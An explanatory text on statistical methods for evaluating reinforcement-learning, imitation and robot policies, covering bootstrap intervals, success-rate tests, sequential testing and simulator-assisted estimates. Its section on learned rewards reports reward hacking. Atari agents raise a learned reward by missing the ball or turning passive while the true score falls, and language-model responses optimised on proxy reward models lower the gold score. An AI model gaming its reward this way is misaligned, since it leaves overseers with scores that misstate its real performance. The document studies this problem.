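A has the better IQM and a 70% probability of improvement over B, but B has the better mean and the smaller gap. The profiles show why. Only six of A's eight runs score above 0.4, compared with all of B's, but three of A's runs score above 0.95 and none of B's do. Someone who can train several agents and keep the best might therefore prefer A, while someone who can train only one might prefer B.

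For the uncertainty of any such summary, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which uses the variation among the existing runs to imitate a repeat of the experiment:

1. For each task separately, draw S scores at random from its S runs. Put each score back after drawing it, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary from the drawn scores.
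3. Repeat these steps thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" refers to the separate draws for each task, which keep every task in every imitation experiment.

### What the re-analysis changed

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on several benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark, researchers had claimed that M-IQN outperformed a version of Rainbow, but the intervals for the two overlapped heavily. The mean scores of M-IQN and another algorithm, DreamerV2, were high partly because of one game, James Bond, where both scored more than 50 times the human reference. Scoring 50 times the reference on one of 55 games adds about 0.9 to the mean, while human-level play on every game would give a mean of 1.

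On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those their developers claimed to have improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, the probability that the UCB-DrAC algorithm outperforms PLR was only 40–50%, although its developers had claimed an improvement. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50–70%.

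Some of the published differences also came from how researchers chose which score to report. The CURL paper reported a maximum over several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

All these agents learned from the task's own reward. The same statistical methods apply to imitation and preference learning, but the typical outliers differ, which affects how well the interquartile mean (IQM) works.

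### Misplaced limits in a benchmark table

The imitation library's developers followed this advice. Their table gives the mean and the IQM for each algorithm over five tasks and ten runs, with 95% bootstrap intervals. But GAIL's IQM of 0.957 lies outside its printed interval of 0.965 to 0.970. For AIRL and behaviour cloning, the interval for the mean ends at the mean.

The most likely cause is that two limits in each pair of intervals have changed places. The developers used rliable, a package from Google Research that can calculate intervals for several summaries at once. If their script then read the resulting grid of limits by rows instead of columns, it would print both lower limits beside the mean and both upper limits beside the IQM. Swapping the two misplaced limits back gives sensible intervals for all four algorithms:

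| Algorithm | Mean | Printed interval | Corrected interval | IQM | Printed interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.792 | 0.709–0.792 | 0.709–0.871 | 0.918 | 0.871–0.974 | 0.792–0.974 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.932 | 0.922–0.932 | 0.922–0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941–0.949 | 0.932–0.949 |
| DAgger | 0.995 | 0.987–0.998 | 0.987–1.003 | 1.004 | 1.003–1.008 | 0.998–1.008 |
| GAIL | 0.939 | 0.900–0.944 | 0.900–0.965 | 0.957 | 0.965–0.970 | 0.944–0.970 |

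The standard deviations in the same table provide an independent check. If s_m is the standard deviation on task m, the standard error of the mean over all tasks is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{S}}.$$

For AIRL this is 0.041, which gives an approximate interval of 0.712 to 0.872. This nearly matches the corrected interval, while the printed one ends at 0.792. The approximate intervals for the other three algorithms also agree with the corrected ones to within 0.007.

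### What trimming hides

The corrected table also shows a weakness of the IQM. AIRL averages only 0.461 on Walker-2D and 0.627 on HalfCheetah, but its IQM over the five tasks is 0.918, close to behaviour cloning's 0.941. Most of AIRL's bad runs are in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM discards. Cloning leads by 0.140 on the mean, with corrected intervals that are far apart, but by only 0.023 on the IQM, with intervals that overlap.

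Agarwal and colleagues developed their advice on Atari, where a few enormous scores distort the mean. In imitation learning, scores far above 1 are rare because 1 is the demonstrator's score, but complete failures are common. Trimming both ends of the distribution therefore has little benefit and removes the results a user most needs to know about. In an extreme case, a method that matched the demonstrator on four tasks and scored zero on a fifth in every run would have an IQM of 1.0, a mean of 0.8 and an optimality gap of 0.2.

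The IQM isn't necessarily more precise in such cases either. AIRL's corrected interval is slightly wider for the IQM than for the mean, probably because nearly a quarter of its runs did badly, so a few more or fewer of them in a resample determine whether any remain after trimming.

A recent example shows how failures affect results from a single task. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, used a language model to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that performed best. One of these learned MountainCar from the task's own reward, so it is not an imitation method, but the statistical problem is the same. A run either learned to reach the top of the hill, for a return of about −130, or never did and scored −200, the worst possible return. Li and colleagues first trained three agents, which averaged −178.6. They noticed that two of the three had failed, and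 trained ten agents instead. These averaged −144.9. From best to worst, and rounded to whole points, their returns were:

−121, −121, −124, −125, −129, −135, −141, −154, −200, −200

If researchers drop the two lowest and two highest scores, the rest average about −135, and the result no longer includes either failure. Neither average describes a typical run. "Eight of ten runs solved the task, with an average return of −131" is shorter and more informative than most statistical summaries.

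If the true failure rate is 20%, as the ten runs suggest, a study with three runs has a 51% chance of having no failures and reporting an average of about −131, a 38% chance of having one failure and reporting about −154, and a 10% chance of having two or more and reporting −177 or worse. The original −178.6 falls in the last group, so it was an unlikely result but not an extremely unlikely one.

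In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere else. The returns over three seeds were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. They report the average, 964.7, although no run scored close to that. They also publish the individual scores and advise readers to see the result as a solution that "sometimes trains".

### What a bootstrap can do with three runs

A bootstrap only resamples existing scores, and three runs on one task provide very few. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement. One of them draws the lowest score all three times, with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for the mean always starts at the lowest score and, by the same argument, ends at the highest. For the robot arm, it runs from 2.9 to 2,887.3.

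Such a "95%" interval contains the true mean less than 95% of the time. If scores are symmetrically distributed, each run has a 50% chance of landing above the true mean, so all three land on the same side of it a quarter of the time. The interval misses the true mean in those cases and contains it only 75% of the time. If none of the three MountainCar runs had failed, resampling them could not have shown that failures occur.

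The stratified bootstrap does better because it combines many tasks, but it still underestimates the uncertainty. Resampling S runs gives a standard error for the mean that is √((S − 1)/S) times the correct value, which is 0.82 times for three runs and 0.95 times for ten. With many tasks, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 89% of the time with three runs and 94% with ten. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of DER and similarly found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs and good from about ten.

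Significance tests are little help when each method has only three runs. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one, a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 1/20, which just reaches the conventional threshold of 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues also advise against significance tests in general, because these tests reduce the result to a yes or no. A test can miss a real difference, or give a significant result for one that is too small to matter.

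Three runs can still be useful when the difference between methods is large. If an old method scores between 0.1 and 0.2 in three runs and a new one between 0.8 and 0.9, few readers will need an interval. Three runs become a problem when researchers use them to claim that a method is reliable or that it improves results by a few per cent.

### Paired runs

To compare two methods, researchers need the uncertainty of the difference between the methods' scores, which they can't get by checking whether the two intervals overlap. Suppose two methods score 0.60 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their 95% intervals are roughly 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.65 to 0.85, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.15 ± 0.14, which excludes zero.

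Pairing can make this estimate more precise. In each pair, one agent of each method trains under conditions that are as similar as possible, for example with the same demonstrations in the same order. The researchers subtract one score from the other and calculate the standard error from the S differences:

$$d_i=x_{A,i}-x_{B,i},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt S}.$$

When both methods are trained on the same sets of demonstrations, an unusually good set helps both, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.20 between runs combines 0.16 from the choice of demonstrations with 0.12 from everything else (0.16² + 0.12² = 0.20²), and that the demonstrations affect both methods equally. With ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 0.089 without pairing and 0.054 with it. Matching that precision without pairing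 would take about 28 runs per method. Kang's ten pairs of ACT policies use this design.

Using the same seed number is not enough to create a useful pair. Li and colleagues trained the original and rewritten versions of each algorithm with the same three seeds, so readers can calculate the standard error of the improvement both ways:

| Algorithm and task | Improvement for each seed | Average | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired |
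|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Walker-2D | 129, 762, 360 | 417 | 573 | 185 |
| SAC on Ant | −1,329, −157, 1,644 | 53 | 686 | 865 |

Pairing seems to help in one case and hurt in the other, but with only three pairs, both results may be due to chance. There is little reason to expect a strong effect, because two agents with the same seed have different experiences as soon as they choose different actions. In preference learning, their queries soon differ too. The demonstrations are easier to share because they stay the same throughout training.

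### Differences that an overall score hides

A stratified bootstrap measures how much the result might change with new training runs on the same tasks. It doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which can matter more. Castro compared DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with its successor Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games. Each comparison used five seeds per game, the IQM and bootstrap intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, but the ranking still changed dramatically with the choice of games.

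The same can happen with the imitation library's results. On Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, AIRL averages 0.957 and behaviour cloning 0.927. When HalfCheetah and Walker-2D are included, AIRL averages 0.792 and cloning 0.932. A paper that tested only the first three tasks could have misled readers about AIRL even with ten runs and correct intervals.

Castro, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now recommends paying less attention to overall scores and analysing each game separately. This is easy with the small sets of tasks typical of imitation research, because a table or plot of every run's score on every task takes up little space when there are five tasks and ten runs. It would also show details missing from the library's table, such as whether AIRL's ten Walker-2D runs were spread evenly from about 0.07 to 0.85 or fell into two groups, five near 0.7 and five near 0.2. Both patterns fit the table's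 average of 0.461 and standard deviation of 0.264, and someone deciding whether to train a second agent would want to know which is right.

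## Comparing policies on robots with few trials

In simulation, testing ten trained policies for 100 episodes each requires little more than computer time. On a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, so even a short task, with 30 seconds per attempt and 20 per reset, would take almost 14 hours for those 1,000 episodes. Researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). Many also test only one trained policy per method. The score is usually coarser too, because an observer marks each trial as a success or a failure and researchers report a success rate instead of an average return.

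In *RoboManipBaselines*, Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025) tested policies in simulation and on a physical robot. In simulation, they used five seeds per method and reported a standard deviation with every success rate. On the physical robot, they reported a single rate per method for each task. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. Averaged over eight tasks, Diffusion Policy succeeded 47.9% of the time, ACT 43.8%, and SARNN, a small recurrent network, 39.6%. At six trials per task, these averages would be 23, 21 and 19 successes in 48 trials, which are too close to rank the three methods. Murooka and colleagues caution that they ran few real trials.

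### An interval for a success rate

The Wilson interval is a good default for small numbers of trials. It contains every true success rate p for which the measured rate p̂ is within z standard errors of p:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

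For 10 successes in 20 trials, p̂ is 0.5 and z²/n is 0.192. The centre of the Wilson interval is (0.5 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.5, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0125 + 0.0024)/1.192 ≈ 0.20, so the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives almost the same answer here. After 20 successes in 20 trials, however, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

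Suppose a second policy succeeds 14 times in 20. Its interval is 48% to 85%, and a 95% interval for the difference between the policies, built from their Wilson intervals, runs from −10 to +45 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.33, meaning that if the policies were equally good and 24 of the 40 trials succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The second policy would need 17 successes to bring p below 0.05. If the true success rates were 50% and 70%, researchers would need about 100 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

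### Running the trials

When two policies are tested on the same robot, one in the morning and the other after dark, no formula can correct for the difference in conditions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the experimental conditions, several measures besides success rate, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures.

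In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the LBM Team at Toyota Research Institute (2025) ran its trials with unusual care. A large behaviour model (LBM) is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team pretrained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared the results with policies trained from scratch on one task each. For every real-world task, it ran 50 trials per policy and condition.

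The team divided these trials into bundles, each with one trial of every policy from the same starting position, in random order, so that gradual changes in lighting or wear affected all policies about equally. To restore the starting position, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid picture of the intended scene. The operator did not know which policy was running, so that knowledge could not affect when they stopped a hopeless attempt or how they judged a doubtful one.

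Researchers also need to fix the success criteria, including the time limit, before the first trial. In the Toyota study, operators decided when to end a real trial, while the simulator stopped at a preset time. Policies that had to turn a mug upright unexpectedly succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level.

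Scoring errors seem to affect about one trial in fifty. At Toyota, people who had not run the trials rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with 2.31% of the success labels. They disagreed with 6.25% of the answers to detailed questions, such as whether the robot had grasped an apple.

Comparing more policies makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Testing every pair of k policies takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, so four policies require six. The LBM Team divided its 5% error allowance among the pairs within each task, a method called the Bonferroni correction, but did not correct across tasks.

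### What 1,340 trials could resolve

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, describes the robot trials behind the earlier comparison of held-out error with success. The robot was an SO-101, an arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. A trial succeeded if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at that point counted as a failure. Every policy faced the same ten arrangements of the balls. Over 17 days, Cowling scored 1,340 trials, including side experiments. These are the successes in the main comparison:

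| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 led ACT by about 40 points, far more than chance would produce. ACT's later leads of 18 and 15 points are uncertain (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Cowling estimates that 40 trials per policy are too few to detect differences smaller than about 25 points. The two policies also ran on different days, and the light was dimmer for π0.5. Toyota's bundles would have avoided this problem.

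The table also doesn't rule out that π0.5 could benefit from more than 25 demonstrations. Each policy trained for the same number of updates regardless of dataset size, so a policy with 200 demonstrations trained on each frame about 17 times less often than one with 12. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 trained on each frame only about twice.

Some effects were large enough to see even with few trials. When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 by training only a small set of added weights, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. When Cowling instead trained the whole part of the network that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Cowling had adopted this second method after a pilot model scored 9 out of 10. A separately trained model for the same setting scored 6 and then 8.

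A checkpoint's score changed by an average of 2 successes out of 10 when it was tested again on the same ten arrangements. One Diffusion Policy checkpoint scored 7 in one test and 2 in another six days later. Across all twelve repeated tests, 40 of 120 arrangements had a different outcome the second time. Cowling would have expected 44 to differ if every trial had been an independent draw at the checkpoint's average success rate. One success on an arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the policy can reliably succeed on it.

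Cowling scored the trials while knowing which policy was running, then checked every label against the recorded joint positions and camera images and made 27 corrections across the 1,340 trials. Sixteen successes became failures, six failures became successes, and five failures changed category. Some of the original errors were slips, such as results entered one row off. Total successes fell from 473 to 463, too small a change to affect the main findings, although individual cells changed by one or two successes.

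### Why repeated looks mislead

Adding trials after seeing a result and then testing again makes an ordinary p-value unreliable. A researcher who gets 14 successes against 10, for example, will be tempted to run 20 more trials of each policy and repeat the test. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the 0.05 level has at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference, but each further test raises the probability of at least one false alarm. For a standard test on roughly normal data, that probability is about 14% with five evenly spaced tests and 19% with ten. A researcher who tests often enough and stops at the first p below 0.05 will eventually declare a difference between identical policies.

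Snyder and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, repeatedly as simulated results arrived. Its false-positive rate rose above the intended 5%. Their own method, STEP, allows a look after every pair of trials:

1. Choose the acceptable false-positive rate α and the largest number of trials per policy, N_max.
2. Spread α evenly over the trials. With α = 0.05 and N_max = 50, each pair of trials may add 0.001 to the probability of a false alarm, so the total may reach 0.02 by the twentieth pair.
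3. Before testing starts, have a computer work out which combinations of success counts are decisive after each pair. It marks as many combinations as it can without exceeding the allowance, whatever success rate two equal policies might share.
4. Run one trial of each policy and look up the counts. Stop if they are decisive, and otherwise continue until N_max. If there is still no decision, report that the comparison is unresolved.

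In a towel-folding task, two checkpoints from the same training run succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. A second experiment tested one policy on cleaning up a spill with familiar and unfamiliar objects. The success rates were 80% and 28%, and 8 trials under each condition were enough.

In a closer comparison, OpenVLA and Octo, two general-purpose robot policies, put a carrot on a plate in 76% and 68% of 100 trials. STEP reached no decision, which doesn't show that the policies are equal. If 76% and 68% were the true success rates, a confident decision would require a limit of about 500 trials per policy.

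STEP's advantage over earlier sequential methods also appeared mainly in hard comparisons. Across three simulated tasks, it needed a total of 392 trials per policy, at most 32% fewer than two older methods, which needed 554 and 578. Running the full batch would have taken 1,500.

Stopping a test early tends to exaggerate the difference between the policies' success rates, a bias that the false-positive rate doesn't measure. This happens because the test is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look larger than it is. Researchers who need a good estimate of the difference, and not just a decision about which policy is better, should keep running trials.

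### Partial credit and continuous scores

Scoring a long task only as success or failure ignores partial progress. A policy that cores and slices an apple but fails to put the knife away gets the same score as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, a sequential test that accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of milestones reached.

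The test works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The researcher starts with X₀ = 1. After the nth pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, the stake becomes

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\bigl(1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\bigr),$$

where ξ_n, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The researcher must set it before seeing the nth pair but may use all earlier results. If the new policy is no better, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, then limits the chance that X ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 0.05, the researcher can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. This is an "anytime-valid" test because the guarantee holds however often someone looks and whenever they stop.

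Suppose the bet is always 0.5 and the scores are only 0 or 1. A pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old policy succeeds multiplies it by 0.5. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6 and end the test. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins. If both policies fail, X doesn't change, so on a very hard task most trials provide no evidence. With partial credit, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would multiply X by 1.2 even though neither policy finished the task. N-SCORE also adjusts the bet during the test based on how the scores vary.

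The guarantee limits how often the test will declare a policy better when it is not. It does not limit the probability that a particular declaration of improvement is wrong, although one theorem in the 2026 paper is worded as if it did.

Snyder and colleagues replayed Toyota's trials on five long tasks, for which the LBM Team had 50 real trials of each policy:

| Task | Trials per policy with success or failure (STEP) | Trials per policy with partial credit (N-SCORE) |
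|---|---|---|
| Install a bicycle brake rotor | Undecided after 50 | Undecided after 50 |
| Slice an apple | Undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Clean up litter | Undecided after 50 | 36 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Set a breakfast table | 15 | 12 |

On real robots, the full batch took 500 trials across both policies, while STEP would have taken 376 and N-SCORE 286. In five simulated tasks, the totals were 2,000, 1,280 and 598, respectively. Most of N-SCORE's further reduction comes from giving partial credit. WSR, an older anytime-valid method, did about as well with the same partial credit, needing 260 real trials and 604 simulated ones. When trials are scored only as success or failure, STEP remains more efficient.

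Partial credit also measures progress rather than completion. The new policy got further through the apple task on average, but the trials don't show that it finishes more often. The milestones and their weights affect the result, so researchers have to fix them in advance, like any other success criterion.

The same test can compare average returns if researchers can set lower and upper bounds on the returns and rescale them to between 0 and 1. On a simulated pendulum, N-SCORE distinguished agents trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms after 267 episodes each, while WSR needed 677. On Hopper, N-SCORE needed 12 episodes each and WSR needed 13.

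### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be systematically too easy or too hard. Prediction-powered inference uses a few real trials to correct this bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. They test the policy in simulation under n + N sets of conditions and repeat n of them, chosen at random, on the real robot. If f_i is the simulated score under conditions i and Y_i the real one, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

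$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second measures the simulator's error where the real result is known. Suppose a policy averages 0.62 over all simulated conditions. In the conditions with real trials, it averages 0.65 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. The estimate is then 0.62 + (0.55 − 0.65) = 0.52.

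With very many simulated trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n},$$

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation. Real trials alone give a variance of σ_Y²/n. The simulator therefore helps only if ρ is greater than σ_f/(2σ_Y). When both kinds of score vary equally, that means a correlation above 0.5.

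Badithela and colleagues first took a diffusion policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects. Each object's real score was the average of attempts from five starting positions, with partial credit for a grasp. The researchers compared real tests of 60 objects alone with a combined estimate that added simulations of those objects and 700 others. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so real tests alone would have needed about 82 objects for the same precision. The researchers report that their method reduced the number of real tests needed by more than 25%.

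For a fine-tuned π0 policy tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. The simulator apparently captured the difference between easy and hard positions but could not predict which objects would cause trouble within the easy ones. If real and simulated results had equal spreads, a correlation of −0.05 would make the variance about 2.1 times that of real trials alone. Researchers should therefore check the correlation on a few pairs before building thousands of simulated scenes.

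The method's guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated conditions come from the same population. Here the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from a separate library, which the researchers filtered for similar categories and shapes. The reliability of the intervals therefore depends on how closely the simulated objects match the real ones.

### Whether another training run would do as well

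All of these intervals and tests leave out the variation between training runs. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) evaluates three ACT policies in simulation on picking up a parcel, turning it and inserting it into a holder. The policies were trained with the same demonstrations and settings and differed only in their random initial weights. From the same 100 starting conditions, they succeeded 100, 70 and 62 times.

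A laboratory that had trained only the first policy would have reported a Wilson interval of 96% to 100%, which is sound for the policy but very misleading for the method. Sequential testing wouldn't help either. If the first policy always succeeds and the second fails 30% of the time, the betting test with a constant bet of 0.5 declares the first better after about 27 pairs on average. That decision is correct for the two policies, but it doesn't compare methods, since both policies come from the same one.

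The LBM Team states that its intervals do not capture the randomness of training. Its combined results cover several tasks, each with its own fine-tuned policy, but those policies all start from the same pretrained model. Cowling tested several training seeds and found that how much the seed mattered depended on the method. With 50 demonstrations, four SmolVLA policies trained with different seeds scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10, whereas the scores of ACT policies varied little more than chance would explain. Ten trials per seed are too few to detect differences much smaller than SmolVLA's.

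As in simulation, dividing a fixed number of trials among several trained policies usually gives a better estimate of the method's performance than running them all on one. This takes more training but no more time on the robot.

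## Scoring an agent when no true reward exists

When a robot's success is easy to recognise, such as a green ball ending up in a basket, an observer can score it in place of a reward function. Other tasks have no such test. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips but had no reward function to score them. The easiest substitute is the reward that the agent learned from its teacher, which scores every episode without extra work but is also the least trustworthy option.

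### When the learned reward rises and the true score falls

Every learned reward has errors, and training steers the agent towards behaviour that the reward scores too highly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of these errors in nine games. They knew each game's true score but withheld it from the agent and blanked it out on the screen. The agent first imitated human demonstrations, then learned by reinforcement learning from a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A scripted teacher answered up to 6,800 queries per run, and human contractors replaced it in some runs.

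To check the reward model, Ibarz and colleagues added up the learned reward and the game score over the same stretches of play and plotted one against the other. A perfect reward model would put the points on a rising straight line. With the scripted teacher, the two mostly agreed, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. With human contractors as teachers, the two disagreed in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes increase its learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

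The researchers took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The published training curves, one run per game, show the learned reward climbing while the game score collapses, so the learned reward alone would have suggested excellent progress. These reward models came from successful runs with the scripted teacher, so a reward model that fits one agent's behaviour well evidently may not fit the next agent's.

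When the teacher kept answering queries during training, the game score sometimes dipped while the learned reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of the learned reward. New clips showed the bad behaviour, and the teacher marked it down. This feedback helps with training, but the learned reward is still unreliable for evaluating the agent because it can rise while the game score falls.

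### Measuring the gap with a "gold" reward

Language models allow a more controlled version of this experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to written prompts, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's responses for the proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

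They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the probabilities of different responses have changed from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

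$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and differ between the two methods. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among more lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

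Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on the gold score. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold score on average, but by half as much. As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score requires some other kind of error. The cause could be errors concentrated in unusual responses, which an optimiser finds but a random sample misses.

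The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of feedback changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in gold reward, Δ:

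$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among possible responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations with any amount of optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.5.

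They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak for that proxy, but the square root predicted significantly better for the two larger ones. Growth in proportion to M fitted badly (57.1%). The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses and didn't train a policy.

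Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the peak of each curve. Someone with only the proxy can't find the peak, so they need a judgement from outside the training loop to know when to stop training.

### Ratings from human comparisons

When no true reward exists, people usually judge how well the agent did. The MineRL BASALT competition used this approach for four tasks in the video game Minecraft that are easy to describe but hard to score by program: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen up a pair of farm animals, and build a house in the style of the village. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest. The organisers ran each agent from fixed test seeds and recorded videos. A contractor watched two agents attempt the same task from the same seed and decided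 which had done better.

A rating system called TrueSkill then turned thousands of these verdicts into scores. It gives each agent an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. Ignoring draws, the predicted chance that agent A beats agent B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β measures how much an agent's performance varies from one match to another. A win raises the winner's μ and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected. An agent with a large σ moves further than one with a long record.

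The organisers rated the agents separately on each task, subtracted the task's average rating, divided by the standard deviation, and averaged the four results. They never divided by less than 1, so that tiny differences would not be magnified on a task where all the agents behaved alike. The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth averaged 0.05. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, and would have come fourth without that task. Shah and colleagues think that repeating the evaluation might well have changed the order of the top three.

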